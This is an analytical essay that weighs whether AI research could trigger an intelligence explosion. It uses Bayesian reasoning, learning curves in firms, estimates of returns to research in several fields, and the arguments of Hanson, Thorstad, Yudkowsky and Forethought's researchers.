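Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion is possible. This figure is only an illustration. If explosions are impossible, firms are certain to stay bounded. If explosions are possible, let p be the chance that firms stay bounded anyway. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after learning that firms have stayed bounded is

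0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7)

If p is 0.9, the estimate is 0.27 / 0.97, or about 28 per cent. If p is 0.5, it is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent would require a p of about 0.12, which means one would have been almost 90 per cent sure of seeing a firm explode.

The right value of p depends on why someone expects an explosion. Someone who believes that any system will accelerate if it reinvests its gains should find the history of firms quite surprising, so their p should be low. Someone who expects an explosion because developers can copy AI researchers and replace them all with better ones should not be surprised, since firms have never been able to do either. The record of firms is therefore much stronger evidence against a general theory of self-improvement than against a theory based on what is special about AI.

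*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, gives an example that helps in choosing p. A manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets pays $5 million for research into a better process, which cuts its costs by 3 per cent. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. If the manufacturer borrowed the money at 8 per cent, the interest alone would be $400,000 a year. The post uses this example to explain why no company has turned its research spending into world domination. The explanation is good, but the manufacturer's accounts would look the same in a world where AI could improve itself explosively, so a p of 0.9 is more reasonable than 0.5.

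The main reason not to put p even closer to 1 is that firms and AI developers may face similar problems. If factories had learning curves close to the threshold for acceleration, that would be some evidence that improvements are easy to find in general, which would make an AI explosion more likely. Their curves are fairly shallow, so we should consider an explosion slightly less likely. The change should be small because the slope also depends on how closely a product's parts are linked and how much a firm wants to spend on improving it.

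The post also argues that the Earth's survival in its current form shows that no recursive process has ever spiralled completely out of control. This adds very little, because anyone able to discuss the question will always find that no such process has destroyed everyone on Earth.

### Why a thousand firms are not a thousand tests

Firms share many of the features that keep them bounded, such as human brains and slow training, so their results are not independent. If they were independent, p should be far lower than 0.9, because so many firms have tried to improve themselves. Even if each had only a small chance of exploding, surely one of a thousand would have done so.

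The table compares the two situations, again starting from 30 per cent. In the middle column, if explosions are possible, each firm has its own 1 per cent chance of setting one off. In the last column, there is a 90 per cent chance that shared human limits prevent an explosion in every firm. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, each firm has its own 1 per cent chance.

| Number of firms that stay bounded | Estimate if each is a separate test | Estimate if firms share limits |
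|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| 100 | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 27.8% |

A thousand firms with bounded learning practically rule out an explosion if each firm is a separate test. But if the firms share limits, the estimated probability of an explosion cannot fall below 27.8 per cent, however many firms we add. After the first few hundred, each new firm is mostly evidence that human firms are bounded, which we already know, rather than evidence that AI will be.

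A smaller number of cases that don't share the same limits would be more informative. The LessWrong post also mentions teachers who train other teachers, computer chips that help engineers design new chips, and biological evolution. Teachers and chip designers also have human brains, so those two cases add less than they seem to. Evolution is a more independent case, but people disagree about what it implies. The post points out that evolution has improved some of its own mechanisms without causing runaway improvement. Yudkowsky points out that going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He takes this as a sign that large gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder, though he admits that the comparison is very simplified.

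### Research as a closer reference class

Research is closer to AI self-improvement than production is, because people do research in order to find improvements. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, examined several fields using Jones's model of innovation, in this form:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (research effort)^λ × (efficiency)^(−β)

Here λ measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at a given moment, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and θ is a constant. The return to research is λ/β, which equals the ratio of the two growth rates when progress is steady.

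*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, contains the best-known estimates of the return to research. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of about 0.27, and the paper's own central estimate is about 0.32. The b of an 80 per cent learning curve is also about 0.32, but this is a coincidence, because b relates productivity to output rather than to research.

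Other industries have very different returns. In semiconductors, each doubling of transistors per chip took roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before, which implies a return of about 5. That is far above 1, but the chips did little of the research. A forecaster who uses "research" as the reference class still has to choose between returns of 0.3 and 5.

The low figure for the whole economy is also less certain than it looks because, as with the thousand firms, the data contain much less information than the number of observations suggests. Erdil and colleagues found that research effort and productivity had risen together so smoothly that 67 years of data were only about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β. The data could not even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. If we assume it had an effect, their estimate of the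 return is about 0.25, but they stress that this assumption has to come from outside the data.

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. Its efficiency, meaning how little computation it needs to play at a given level, grew by 55 per cent a year, while the number of tests contributors ran each day grew by 23 per cent a year. Dividing these growth rates gives a return of 2.4, but their full statistical model gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is little more than one standard error above that estimate, so the Stockfish data do not settle which side of it software research is on.

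Dividing growth rates works only when progress has settled into a steady pattern. For Stockfish, it gave a return of 2.4 instead of 0.825, an almost threefold overstatement. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar division to get their return of about 1 for AI research. Nobody has shown that their figure has the same bias, but it could be wrong by more than the distance between their loop gain and the threshold.

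For each of four other areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run measure of progress, and they measured effort by the number of authors publishing in the field. Their median estimates were 1.1 for linear programming (a method for planning problems), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for solvers of logical puzzles. Only the last was clearly above 1, as the 90 per cent intervals for the other three extended well below it.

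These fields may also be unusually successful. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many kinds of algorithm applied to very large problems. Close to half had hardly improved over several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter did so in under a year. A forecaster who looks only at fields known for their progress will therefore be too optimistic about software in general. Language models belong in the fastest group, because the compute needed to train one to a given standard has halved about every eight months. That is good evidence about AI so far, but progress in language models could still slow later.

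Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the return for a developer that has fully automated its research but has no additional compute. After adjustments for scarce compute and for AI getting smarter, the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The next table compares these cases.

| Case | Is the task fixed? | Does the learner change? | Does know-how copy? | Return measured |
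|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Mostly | Routines and training do, brains do not | Partly, through equipment | Usually 0.07 to 0.74 for each unit of experience (b) |
| American economy | No | Education and tools do, brains do not | Published ideas do, personal skill does not | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Semiconductors | The goal is, the designs are not | Design software does, brains do not | Designs do, factory skill less so | About 5 |
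| Stockfish | Yes | Testing tools do, brains do not | The code does, exactly | 0.825 |
| Four other software fields | Mostly | Tools do, brains do not | Published methods do | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| AI developers | No | Models and training methods do, human staff much less | Code and weights do, staff know-how does not | About 1 so far, or a median of 1.2 once AI does all the research |

Returns are mostly higher in software than in factories, so factories seem a pessimistic reference class. But researchers measured the software returns in computation saved, and a program that needs half the computation is not necessarily twice as useful for research. Copying code exactly does not guarantee a high return either, as Stockfish shows.

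People did nearly all the research in every row except the last. Those earlier cases can therefore help estimate how quickly improvements get harder to find, but not how much an improved AI would contribute to the next round of research. Whether a high return leads to acceleration depends on that contribution, and only AI developers can provide data on it.

### How the main positions hold up

Hanson is sceptical of "foom", in which a single weak AI system improves itself within days or weeks until it surpasses everyone else combined, but he does not expect future growth to follow a learning curve. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, he reasoned from four earlier jumps in growth rates, beginning with animal brains and ending with industry, that another might come within a century. The world economy would then take between a week and a month to double. In *Foom Update*, he wrote that foom was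 not impossible but looked unlikely, partly because the impressive new systems of the time had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement".

That observation is now out of date, since coding agents have rewritten their own software and carried better methods of improvement into new tasks. Hanson's other observation, that the best AI systems were only slightly better than their closest rivals, is a stronger argument against one system pulling far ahead, but not against several developers accelerating together. A more basic problem for Hanson is that his preferred method, applying the tested concepts of growth economics, no longer clearly favours his side. Eth and Davidson use it too, and for some plausible returns it predicts an explosion.

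Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt an explosion: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical limits exist, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He argues that defenders of an explosion have not met their burden of proof, not that an explosion is impossible. His standard is demanding, since it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines exceed humans by about as much as humans exceed mice.

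Thorstad's second reason gives the most support for extending the record of firms to AI. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first, and says this is "a feature of problems, not agents". If he is right, replacing human researchers with AI would not stop ideas from getting harder to find. This is a good answer to the claim that the Lucas critique makes past data useless, because it identifies something that should stay the same when the researchers change. But it doesn't mean that progress must slow. In semiconductors, ideas became much harder to find, yet the return to research was about 5. Better research tools can offset the growing difficulty, and whether they do depends on how much each discovery improves the tools.

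Thorstad's argument about computing power is weaker. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a given gap between two players means the same chance of winning at any level. By Erdil and colleagues' conversion for Stockfish, doubling the program's efficiency adds about 99 rating points. Ignoring draws, that multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by nearly 1.8. Regular doublings would therefore make those odds grow exponentially, even though the rating rises linearly. The shape of the curve depends on the choice of scale, so it cannot show whether AI research will accelerate.

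Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving AI would probably grow much faster than human progress has, because it could invest its gains in larger, faster and better-designed minds. He illustrates the danger of relying on past curves with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. As they withdrew a control rod in steps, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off each time, until the last step, when it rose without levelling off. Fermi predicted this because he understood the reaction, whereas someone extrapolating from the earlier readings would have expected another plateau.

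Fermi could make that prediction because he had good estimates of how neutrons behave in uranium. Nobody has comparable estimates of how much a given improvement in AI helps to produce the next one, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A causal model with unknown quantities can fit almost any history and still be wrong about the future, which is why Hanson asked people to test new concepts on familiar cases first. Yudkowsky's example gives a good reason not to treat past plateaus as proof of future ones, but it doesn't show whether AI research is close to the point where progress would stop levelling off.

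Eth and Davidson try to estimate whether better software alone could cause an explosion once AI can do all AI research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, and find that software has probably improved faster. In their model, AI's contribution to research would therefore outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so progress would accelerate. They accept that limited compute and long training runs would slow progress, but think a developer could plausibly work around both.

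The most direct challenge to their calculation concerns compute. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compute at AI laboratories has grown at a rate of 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, total effort has grown at about 1.15, and the return to research is about 0.96. When compute stays fixed, better AI can increase only the third of effort that comes from labour, so the loop gain falls to about 0.32, no higher than that of an ordinary factory with a fixed workforce. The result depends on the two-thirds share, and the post proposes experiments to test assumptions of this kind.

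Forethought's later analysis adjusts for limited compute and still gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress will accelerate after full automation. It gives the same chance that software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, but only about 20 per cent for more than ten years. Its model caps how efficient software can become, so the acceleration eventually ends. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

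If p is 0.9, someone who accepts the 60 per cent figure should lower it to about 57 per cent after considering the record of firms. The dispute over compute matters much more. If the loop gain is close to 0.32, acceleration without more compute is unlikely regardless of how firms learned. If it is close to Forethought's median of 1.2, the long history of bounded learning in firms is only a weak reason to doubt such acceleration.
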